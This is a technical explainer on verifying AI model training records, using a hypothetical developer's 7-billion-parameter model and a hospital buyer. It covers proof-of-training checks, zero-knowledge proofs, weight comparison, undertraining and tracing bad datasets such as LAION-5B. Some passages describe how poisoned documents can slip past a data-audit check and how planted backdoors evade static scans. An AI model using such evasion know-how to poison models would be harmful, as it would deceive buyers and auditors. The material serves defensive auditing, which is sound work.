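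### Testing for traces of the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed another test in 2023, which they call proof of training data. Language models briefly retain recent training examples better than older ones. If Heron used a batch just before saving a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the batch's text unusually well, and later checkpoints should predict it progressively less well. The auditor measures how well each checkpoint predicts the declared data and checks whether the pattern fits the declared order.

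The auditor's work is mostly running the saved checkpoints on samples of text, which takes much less computation than repeating the training. The method can expose a developer that lists data it never used, but is much worse at finding data the developer left off the list. Heron could train on all the declared text, add a few hundred poisoned documents, and still show the expected pattern on the declared text. In their comparison, Liu and Sharma found that the method often missed added data.

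OVIG tested a version of this check on Qwen3-4B against its harder attack, which succeeded in 86% of cases, as often as with no check. This is a serious weakness for an auditor worried about poisoning.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

To make a zero-knowledge proof of its training, Heron first commits to the dataset and the starting weights. Its software then turns each training step into a long list of equations and produces a proof that some set of values satisfies all of them. The hospital checks the proof, usually in less than a second.

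Making the proof takes the most computing resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the developer has to account for every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model requires about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

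The table below compares Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), with the systems in *VeriLoRA* (2025) and in *zkLLMPoT* by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026).

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, which changes only small matrices added to the model | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
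| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on text chosen by the auditor | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps they prove. Its fastest reported proof took 122 seconds, for a 3-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving Heron's planned run would take at least 141 days on one GPU. Heron could spread the work over many GPUs, but would then need far more for the proofs than for the training.

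zkLLMPoT is faster because it skips the training altogether. Heron commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and Heron proves how well the model predicts it. Heron cannot tune the model to the text because it learns the choice too late. The cost therefore doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

Committing to the weights adds about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model, but the developer does it only once. Liang and colleagues calculated the published proof times by timing the model's main operations separately, on made-up data of the right size, and adding the results. The proof covers only the model's score. In CoSAI's terms, it supports a property claim, so it could show that a model is weak but not which data went into a strong one.

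Proofs of the training steps themselves have other weaknesses besides the computation they require. They cover a simplified whole-number version of the arithmetic, which differs slightly from what the GPUs calculated. They also reveal the training method, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, and many companies treat that as a trade secret. And they usually take the dataset as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the developer freely chooses or forges the dataset, and says that this is consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. A proof could therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that Heron trained on `web-mix-v3` without showing whether that dataset contained poison.

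In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could handle the largest models. The developer would publish digests of some intermediate values during training, and the auditor would install a device to record the traffic between machines. The auditor would pick steps at random, and for each one the developer would have to prove that the declared calculation led to both the published digests and the observed traffic. The proof would cover the arithmetic the GPUs actually did, and the developer could keep the model's architecture secret.

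They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. The main expense is making the GPUs give exactly the same result every time, which added 1.6–8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimate leaves out the cost of the proofs.

Auditors can't use the full system yet because nobody has built it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Many leading models use at least one of these. Still, the proposal makes a good case that the present costs aren't a permanent barrier.

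### Hardware attestation

When a trusted execution environment attests to the training program, the auditor doesn't have to repeat or prove the calculation. This method needs the least extra computation to give strong evidence about a whole run. Atlas, for example, added less than 8% to the time needed to fine-tune small models, but couldn't fully verify the GPUs.

Side-channel attacks remain a risk, and the auditor has to trust the company that made the processor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that governments that distrust each other may not accept evidence that depends on one of the few companies that make this hardware. They also estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

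The attestation is also useful only if somebody has examined the training script for undeclared downloads or the system blocks them.

The hospital is unlikely to do any of these tests itself, because it doesn't have Heron's data or 64 spare GPUs. More realistically, an independent auditor would re-run a random sample of the training under a confidentiality agreement and sign a summary of the result. The hospital would then have to trust the auditor, but that may be easier than trusting the company that wants to sell it a model.

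### Comparing the weights of two models

The claim that a model was trained from scratch is important and is easier to test, because the evidence is in the finished model and an auditor doesn't need any training data. If Heron makes this claim about `heron-7b`, the auditor can compare the model's weights with those of public models that Heron might have copied. The same comparison can test a claim that a model does come from a particular base.

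*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a way to do this with exact probabilities, under certain assumptions about how the developers built and trained the two models. The method relies on the fact that shuffling the units inside a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Two models that started from separate random weights should therefore match no better in their original order than after a shuffle. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the order of the units, so a copied model will match its base much better before the shuffle.

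The auditor might measure the similarity once, then shuffle one model 999 times and measure it again each time. If the models are independent, the original order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the best match. The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked after long fine-tuning.

A developer who wanted to hide a copied model could shuffle its units before release. The researchers therefore propose a second test, which first matches units that behave alike in the two models. This test is meant to withstand disguises and changes of architecture, and it can also find a single copied part inside a larger model.

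*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) deals with a source of false alarms. Most modern language models are stacks of blocks, each of which adds its result to its input. Training gives all such models a similar pattern in their weights, so two unrelated models can look like relatives. Thakur and Khoury remove this common pattern and compare what is left in each block.

They tested the method on small networks and on versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Some were descendants that the researchers had fine-tuned, merged, quantized or pruned (removed some weights from). Others were trained independently or distilled (trained to imitate another model's answers). Every descendant scored higher than every unrelated or distilled model. They report this as an AUROC of 1.0, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than an unrelated one.

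They also tried ten public checkpoints connected with LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta, and correctly classified three as related and seven as unrelated. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that wrongly classified 35% of unrelated models as related would still have about a 5% chance of getting all seven right, so this result would be weak evidence in a lawsuit.

The score is also symmetric, so it shows that two models share ancestry but not which came first. Dated signatures in a public log could help establish the order. The method treats distilled models as unrelated, so it won't detect that a company trained its model on the answers of a competitor's model.

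In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) try to make these comparisons routine. Their tool reads 100–300 megabytes from a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with a database of known base models. It gives one of eight verdicts with a probability, and may leave the case undecided. It can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. In one test with a published recipe, it recovered each parent's share to within 0.011.

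### When there is no record

Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool partly because so many models have no recorded history. They report that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent model. Some of these have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but others have a parent that the developer didn't name, and a blank entry doesn't show which. The entry is optional, and Hugging Face doesn't verify it, so a completed entry could also be wrong.

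What else a user can learn depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Liu and Sharma divide releases into three types:

| Type of release | Weights and architecture | Training data | Training procedure and hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open training | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Open weights | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Access over the internet only | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

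These are broad categories, and some developers publish more than the table suggests. But a user who can download a model's weights may still not know how the developer trained it. If a company only lets users query the model over the internet, they can't even compute a digest of the weights.

Governments have a similar problem with the largest developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that enforcement depends on the developer reporting that figure.

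Few models come with a full record, so a company that rejected all the others would have little to choose from. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every model must pass before anyone in the organisation can fine-tune or deploy it. The gate examines the model and any signed claims about its training and release, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. It checks the file format, verifies any signatures and training records, and scans the files for malicious code. Companies that already monitor running software can add evidence from their monitoring tools. The gate also records each decision and the reasons for it.

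Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model and tokenizer from a public site. The files are unsigned, and their format lets them run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would fix the problem, such as converting it to a safer format or getting a signature from the publisher. If the company has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and the gate blocks the model if it starts unexpected programs or tries to contact an outside server.

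Quarantine is a sensible response to missing evidence, since most undocumented models are probably harmless. An unsigned model, for example, may come from a student who never learned to sign one. The hospital should be stricter when evidence contradicts the record. If a model's digest still doesn't match after a second download, nobody should use the model until someone has explained the mismatch.

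Even models that pass the gate should run with limited permissions and restricted network access. Tan and colleagues recommend this because static scans can't reliably find subtle backdoors.

Tan and colleagues have not yet reported results, but they plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They define coverage as the share of steps in these attacks that trigger at least one rule. A gate that flagged everything would score perfectly, so their plan to count false alarms on clean models is at least as important. They also intend to measure delays, how often staff make exceptions, and how many quarantine notices include next steps.

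The gate may be unworkable if too many models need exceptions. If a company required every record to name a base model or state that there was none, it would probably have to quarantine most of the models on Hugging Face. Someone would have to review each one, and might start approving them without checking after the first few hundred.

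## Using the record to spot an undertrained model

Once the hospital trusts Heron's record, it can use the record to judge how well `heron-7b` was trained. People call a model undertrained if training stopped before the end of its schedule, or if it used too little data for the model's size and purpose, even if training went to plan. `heron-7b` has both problems, and they show up in different fields of the record.

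To find an unfinished run, the hospital compares `steps` in `heron_plan` with `stepsCompleted` in `heron_outcome`. Heron was supposed to train for 100,000 steps but completed only 20,000. The hospital also checks `stopReason`, because some developers stop early on purpose. To find out how much data the model was trained on, the hospital multiplies `stepsCompleted` by `sequencesPerStep` and `sequenceLength`, then compares the result with `parameters`. If the record lacked Heron's extra fields, the hospital would have to get these numbers from the configuration file and the logs.

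Comparing planned and completed steps takes a few seconds. Deciding whether a model saw enough data is harder, because the amount of data that developers consider normal for a model of a given size has risen more than a thousandfold since 2020.

### Tokens and computation in Heron's run

```
planned:    100,000 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 419 billion tokens
completed:   20,000 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈  84 billion tokens
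```

With 7 billion parameters, that is 12 tokens per parameter instead of 60.

The same numbers give the amount of computation. To predict a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore needs about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For Heron, that is 3.5 × 10²¹ out of a planned 1.8 × 10²². *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares this estimate with a detailed count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The estimate was within 10% for all six, and within 1% for the largest.

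The hospital can use this figure to test the step count. Heron's 64 GPUs ran for 40 hours, so each one averaged about 380 trillion operations per second. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion at the 16-bit precision common in training, and 40% of the maximum is normal for a large run. If somebody had changed `stepsCompleted` to 100,000, each GPU would have had to average about 1,900 trillion, which is close to the chip's theoretical limit even at 8-bit precision. The hospital could reject that claim without repeating any training, as long as the platform itself recorded the times and the number of GPUs.

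The formula also gives a fair estimate of the number of training tokens when a developer discloses only the computation and the number of parameters. The estimate is the computation divided by six times the number of parameters.

### Stopping partway through a schedule

Heron's cosine schedule sets the learning rate at each step as follows, ignoring any warm-up at the start:

```
learning rate = peak × ½ × (1 + cos(π × steps completed / steps planned))
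```

After 20% of the schedule, the learning rate is still 90% of its peak. It falls to half its peak at the midpoint and to about 10% after 80% of the steps. `heron-7b` never had the small updates at the end that let the weights settle.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how much this matters by training models with schedules 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 or 5 times as long as the actual run. Performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long. Heron's schedule was five times as long as its run, the most extreme case they tried. If the people training Heron had known that the run would stop at 20,000 steps, they could have set the schedule to end there and got a better model from the same data and GPUs.

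These results also suggest that a buyer could reasonably accept a cosine run that completed 80,000 of its 100,000 scheduled steps, since a run that completes 80% of its steps has a schedule 25% too long. Insisting on 95,000 steps is stricter than this evidence requires.

The threshold doesn't apply to every schedule. Some developers keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. They can stop early without much harm if they start lowering it sooner, but a run that completed 90% of its steps and never lowered the rate could produce a worse model. A field for the learning rate at the last step would cover both kinds of schedule and would be easy to add to Heron's record.

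Scores from the middle of a run can also be misleading. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two common optimizers, the methods that turn errors into changes in the weights. The optimizer that finished notably better was behind until about 80% of the way through the schedule, so someone comparing them at the point where Heron stopped would have chosen the worse optimizer.

An unfinished run can at least be fixed. If Heron kept the full checkpoint, it could complete the remaining 80,000 steps in about 160 hours on the same machines. It could also lower the learning rate to zero over a few thousand extra steps, which would probably repair much of the damage from the unfinished schedule but would not make up for the missing data.

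### Estimating the cost of the missing data

Researchers estimate the effect of missing data with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of training. The version from Hoffmann and colleagues is

```
L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β
```

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
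- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text completely.
- A and α set the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for a limited amount of data.

They estimated the standard formula's five constants from more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the result by recovering 240 data points from the coloured dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted those points badly, for two reasons. First, the 2022 paper rounded them too much. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the program that estimated the constants stopped before it reached the best answer.

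The table applies three sets of constants to Heron's model.

| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at 84 billion tokens | Loss at 419 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 2.23 | 2.10 | 0.130 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 2.20 | 2.08 | 0.117 |
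| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 2.21 | 2.12 | 0.094 |

With all three, the missing data makes the model worse, but the estimated harm is almost 40% higher with the published constants than with the corrected ones. This means the shorter run gives the right next token about 9% less probability on average with the corrected constants, and about 12% less with the published ones.

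Both figures are probably too low for `heron-7b`, because the formula assumes each run completed a schedule of the right length. The hospital also shouldn't compare either figure with the losses in Heron's log. A different tokenizer or mix of text changes the scale of the loss, so only the difference between two predictions is much use.

The same formula is behind the best-known rule of thumb in the field, about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of 70 billion parameters, but those of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the 2022 paper. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%,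 but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion about Heron either, but a record should still state how the developer counted parameters.

`heron-7b` was trained on 12 tokens per parameter rather than 20, but that shortfall hardly matters. With the corrected constants, the best use of the same computation would have been a model of about 5.4 billion parameters trained on 108 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is only 0.002 lower than Heron's. Finishing the planned run would have lowered the loss by nearly 50 times as much. The ratio shows whether a developer divided computation sensibly between model size and data, but Heron's main problem was that its training used only a fifth of the planned computation.

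### BERT and the large models of 2020–2022

Researchers have used published training details to show that some well-known language models were undertrained. Google reported training BERT for a million updates, each on 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated the training with variations and concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was "significantly undertrained".

They used the design of the larger BERT and roughly the same text, but trained on about three times as many sequences. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 86.6% to 89.0%. Longer training doesn't account for the whole gain, because they also changed how words were hidden during training and dropped one of BERT's two training tasks. In a later comparison, they changed only the length of training, from 100,000 to 500,000 steps. Both runs used ten times as much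 text as before. The MNLI score rose from 89.3% to 90.2%, and a reading comprehension score rose from 87.7 to 89.4. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting.

Neither of the simple checks would have caught this. BERT completed its schedule, and its published settings allow for up to 131 billion training tokens, or about 1,200 per parameter for the smaller version. The actual ratio was lower because BERT's developers used shorter sequences for most of the run, but it was probably still in the hundreds. The ratio is misleading here because BERT went through the same 16 gigabytes of text about 40 times and learned by guessing a hidden 15% of the tokens, while the scaling law describes models that predict every token. The published details allowed Liu and colleagues to repeat the training, but they needed new training runs to show that BERT could have been better.

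For the large models of 2020 to 2022, the published parameter count and number of training tokens were almost enough to spot an undertrained model. Developers had used their growing budgets mostly to build larger models, and typically trained on about 300 billion tokens whether the model had 175 billion parameters or 530 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of that size needed at least 3.7 trillion to make good use of its computation.

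They tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 62 tasks in a second collection.

The two models also differed in optimizer, tokenizer and data mix, and there were only two runs at this scale. Even so, a model a quarter of Gopher's size clearly outperformed it, which is hard to explain unless Gopher was trained on too little data.

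Since then, anyone who knows a model's size and token count has been able to do the division. But neither case shows that ordinary buyers would do it, or draw the right conclusion from a signed record. Both groups were specialists working from research papers, and the first of the longer BERT runs alone took 1,024 GPUs for about a day. To test Google's 2023 suggestion directly, researchers could give buyers finished and unfinished versions of the same model, some with records and some without, and count how often the buyers picked the finished one.

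### How much data current models get

Developers now go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | Up to 9 trillion | Up to 7,300 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 |
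| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion active) | 32 trillion | 113 (2,500 active) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion | 21 (670 active) |

The figures for Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 come from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), and the figures for the two newest models come from DeepSeek (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-to-1 rule minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users will train it far past that ratio.

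DeepSeek's models use only some of their parameters for each token. Dividing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training tokens by its total parameters gives almost exactly the old rule's ratio, but dividing by its active parameters gives more than thirty times that ratio. A record for this kind of model needs both counts. The computation formula needs the active count, and the scaling law's constants may not apply because they come from models that use every parameter for every token.

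By these standards, `heron-7b` would have had little data even if Heron had finished the run. Sixty tokens per parameter is about a thirtieth of what Llama 3 8B received. How much that matters depends on how quickly the benefits of more data diminish. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training more than 100 models with complete schedules. Average accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter model rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, but doubling the data to 160 billion added less than a point. In general, the gains became small at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

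The effect of too little data is clearer in the models' later performance at mathematics. Qi and colleagues gave models with 4 billion parameters the same extra mathematical text and the same fine-tuning. When each model's answer was the most common of 16 attempts, the one first trained on 80 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, got 13.2% of the problems right, and the one first trained on 160 billion got 26.4%. A buyer who wants a base model for this kind of work should therefore be wary of one that only just meets the old rule. These were small models trained on one type of web text, but commercial developers evidently also find it worthwhile to train much further.

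Buyers can often do this check without a provenance record. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open models and found that 29 gave the number of training tokens and 12 gave the amount of computation. Only one gave both figures and described the data mix in enough detail to rebuild it. Two language models did most of the reading, and a third settled their disagreements, which were most frequent on the data mix. The token counts are more reliable, but they are unsigned, and a report may describe a whole family of models rather than the file the buyer downloaded.

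### When longer training makes fine-tuning harder

A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model may do better with one trained on fewer tokens. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Afterward, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one trained on 1.5 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints had been better.

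They didn't see the effect in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. Heron's model was trained on only 12 tokens per parameter, so the effect isn't a risk for it.

They think this happens because long training makes the weights fragile, so a change of the same size does more damage. They tested this by adding random noise to the weights. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also differed in learning rate, which could have affected the result, so they trained much smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete learning rate schedule. The damage from a given amount of noise still grew with the number of training tokens.

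Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the problem to the falling learning rate. In two models whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of the run, the weights' sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one, SmolLM3, fine-tuning also began to do more damage at that point. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

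If they are right, `heron-7b` may keep more of its abilities during fine-tuning than the finished model would, because its learning rate had barely fallen. But it also has fewer abilities to keep, so I don't expect this to make up for its undertraining.

Weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, also affects fine-tuning. For *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), researchers trained nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned each version on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, more weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards. A record that lists weight decay is therefore more useful to these buyers than one that gives only token counts and losses.

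### False alarms and misses

The token check will wrongly flag many fine-tuned models. If the hospital fine-tunes `heron-7b` on 70 million tokens of clinical notes, the new record will show 0.01 tokens per parameter, which is normal for fine-tuning. The check should use the record of the base model's original training.

If that record is missing, the checker is likely to make the opposite mistake and accept an undertrained model. The hospital's fine-tuning run could complete every planned step and look healthy even though the base model's training stopped a fifth of the way through its schedule. Restarts can also make the step count misleading. If each restart has its own record, the last one may cover only 30,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, so the checker has to follow the chain of checkpoints and add up the steps.

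Token counts are also a poor guide to whether a distilled model is undertrained. A student model that learns from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token gets more information from each training token than a model that sees only the correct one, so it could be excellent after far fewer tokens than ordinary training needs. Qwen3 8B learned partly from larger Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek used distillation to combine several specialised models into one.

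Stopping training early can be good practice. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models, they allowed up to ten passes through the data and chose when to stop by checking scores on separate examples. The record of such a run might show only four of the ten passes, yet the model could be better than one trained for all ten. A buyer should worry much less about a `stopReason` of "no further improvement" than about one of "time limit".

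A training token count includes repeats, so it can hide a shortage of distinct data. If `web-mix-v3` contained only 42 billion tokens, Heron's full schedule would have gone through it ten times, and the record would still show 419 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that made less than one pass through the data, so it can't be relied on to predict how much a tenth pass helps. Repetition can also vary by source. Their Chinchilla run went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but used only 13% of its computer code. To work out how often each source was repeated, the buyer needs its size and its share of the mix.

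The hardest case to catch is a complete run with poor settings. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller BERT design with three different batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each and keeping the computation and the number of passes through the text the same. Perplexity, a measure of error for which lower is better, ranged from 3.68 to 3.99. All three runs would pass both checks, and a badly chosen learning rate could do much more harm. A framework fault that stops some weights from updating would also leave the step count intact. The loss log is the best place to look for such problems, particularly if the buyer can compare it with the log of a similar run.

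### Evidence that needs no record

The hospital can also test the model directly. A benchmark measures how well the model does the work, which is what the hospital cares about, but it is a poor guide to how long the developer trained the model. Qi and colleagues trained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens and found them competitive with TinyLlama-1B and Qwen1.5-4B, which were trained on 2 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, about six and nine times as many.

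Benchmarks also compare a model only with others that already exist. Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU was well above GPT-3's 43.9%, but the score alone didn't show that the same amount of computation could have trained a model that scored 67.6%. Comparing a model's size and token count with those of other models is a better way to spot undertraining.

The weights themselves may hold some clues. To measure sensitivity, the hospital would add a fixed amount of random noise to the weights, run the model on ordinary text and see how much its predictions changed. Given what Rofin and colleagues found, an unusually small change might mean that the learning rate never came down. But they measured models with known histories to explain fine-tuning, which is easier than diagnosing a model whose history is unknown. The hospital would need finished models of the same design for comparison, and other settings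 might affect the result.

The open-source tool WeightWatcher fits a curve to the eigenvalues of each weight matrix and flags layers whose curve suggests undertraining. The eigenvalues summarise how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The tool needs no training or test data. It could point to a weak layer, but it couldn't show whether a time limit or a bad learning rate was the cause.

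For `heron-7b`, the pair of step counts is still the quickest evidence, if the hospital believes them. The hospital should then test the model on notes from its own patients to decide whether it is good enough to use. If it is, the hospital might reasonably use it and ask Heron when it plans to run the other 80,000 steps.

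## Using the record to find poisoned or otherwise bad training data

The hospital also has to ask what was in `heron-7b`'s training data. An attacker may have poisoned it by altering or planting examples to make the model misbehave. The data may also be illegal to hold, mislabelled by a faulty program, or used without permission.

If somebody has already reported a dataset as bad, Heron can use its provenance records to look up which of its models used it. If nobody has, Heron has to discover the bad data itself, and the records can at best help it decide where to look. Discovery also needs other tools, and the most worrying attacks are very hard to discover.

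### Which models used LAION-5B?

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images, each with a caption. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to child sexual abuse imagery, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 cases. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, took it offline. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite the case as an example of what happens when a dataset has too little oversight and documentation.

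By then developers had been using the list for well over a year. The best-known model trained on it was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that anyone could download. Its model card named the data and described several rounds of training, each of which started from the previous version:

| Version | Starting point | Training data | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Random weights | The English part of LAION-5B, then a high-resolution subset | 431,000 |
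| 1.2 | Version 1.1 | A subset that a program had scored as attractive | 515,000 |
| 1.5 | Version 1.2 | A similar subset | 595,000 |

The model had inherited weights from a model trained on the whole English part of LAION-5B. To find this out from provenance records, an investigator would have to follow the base model field back through two earlier checkpoints. Somebody who checked only the last round of training would conclude that the model had been trained on just a small, filtered part of the dataset.

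Stable Diffusion was easy to check because its developers had disclosed the training data. Outsiders had no comparable way to check image generators whose developers kept their data secret.

Even the model card doesn't settle whether the model learned from any of the illegal images. Some links may have been dead when the developers downloaded the data, and a filter may have removed other images. A full training record would have answered most of the questions that investigators had:

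| Question | Where the answer would be |
|---|---|
| Did the run use LAION-5B or part of it? | The dataset's name and digest, and the subset's own record, which links to the full list |
| Which images did the developer download? | A digest of every image, with the download date |
| Which images did the developer discard? | The filter's version and settings, and a digest of what remained |
| Did an earlier version of the model use the data? | The digest of the base model or checkpoint |
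| Which later models started from this one? | The same field in the records of those models |

The image digests would have been particularly useful because child-protection organisations keep digests of known abuse images and could have compared them with the developer's list without anyone opening or sending an image. Perceptual hashes would also have helped them find resized copies.

In August 2024 LAION published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B. LAION had removed 2,236 of about 5.5 billion links because they matched lists from child-protection groups. People who held the old list could delete any entry missing from the new one, but the replacement did not change models that developers had already trained on the old list. It also left two nearly identical datasets with similar names in circulation, so a record that gives only the name "LAION" is ambiguous.

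The same lookup works for less serious problems. If a court rules that Heron had no right to use a collection of books, or an engineer finds that a labelling program has been swapping two categories, Heron again needs a list of the models that used the data.

### Following the data into other models

Thousands of people fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce particular styles or characters. Their training records, if they had kept any, might have listed only a few dozen pictures and the base model. A search for LAION-5B therefore has to cover descendants, and these include models trained on images that Stable Diffusion generated. The search goes like this:

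1. Start with the digest of the bad dataset.
2. Find every dataset whose record lists it as an input. Repeat the search with each of those datasets until no new ones turn up.
3. Find every model whose record lists any of these datasets.
4. Find every model made from one of those models by fine-tuning, merging or compression.
5. Find every dataset that any of these models generated, and return to step 2 with those.

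The result is a list of models that the bad data could have affected. Some of them will be unaffected, for example because a developer's filter removed the illegal images before training. If the records include the filter and the digest of its output, investigators can clear those models without retraining them.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system that would support this kind of search. It adapts a Microsoft system for tracing the origin of photographs and videos. Each dataset, program and model has a manifest, a signed document that contains the item's digests and points to the manifests of anything it came from. For example, a model's manifest points to the manifests of its training and validation data and, if the model was fine-tuned, of its base model. The manifests form a graph that people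 can follow in either direction.

Each pointer leads from a newer artifact to an older one, so finding what was built from an artifact requires the newer manifests. Heron can read `heron-7b`'s manifest to see what it was made from, but it can't find a stranger's fine-tuned version unless the stranger's manifest is somewhere Heron can search. Stokes and colleagues provide a shared database for this. It would be useful only if most developers contributed to it, and most models on Hugging Face don't even name a parent.

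Their manifests can also state that two datasets are "facsimiles", meaning that the publisher considers them related. For example, one might be a training set, test set or smaller sample made from the other. A search for the digest of the full dataset would miss a sample of it unless a pointer or a facsimile statement connected the two.

A company can also look up a dataset before training on it. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a company with records for every step can write rules that a program applies automatically to reject a bad dataset before anyone has paid to train on it. At present, a company may find the problem only when it reviews the finished model for release. Changing one byte of a dataset would be enough to get around a list of banned digests. Chaudhuri and colleagues want training jobs to accept only approved datasets, which is stricter and harder to evade but requires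 someone to approve every dataset.

### A valid digest for poisoned data

A digest shows only that data has not changed since it was hashed. As with the Wikipedia snapshots, data that an attacker poisoned before then will pass every later check.

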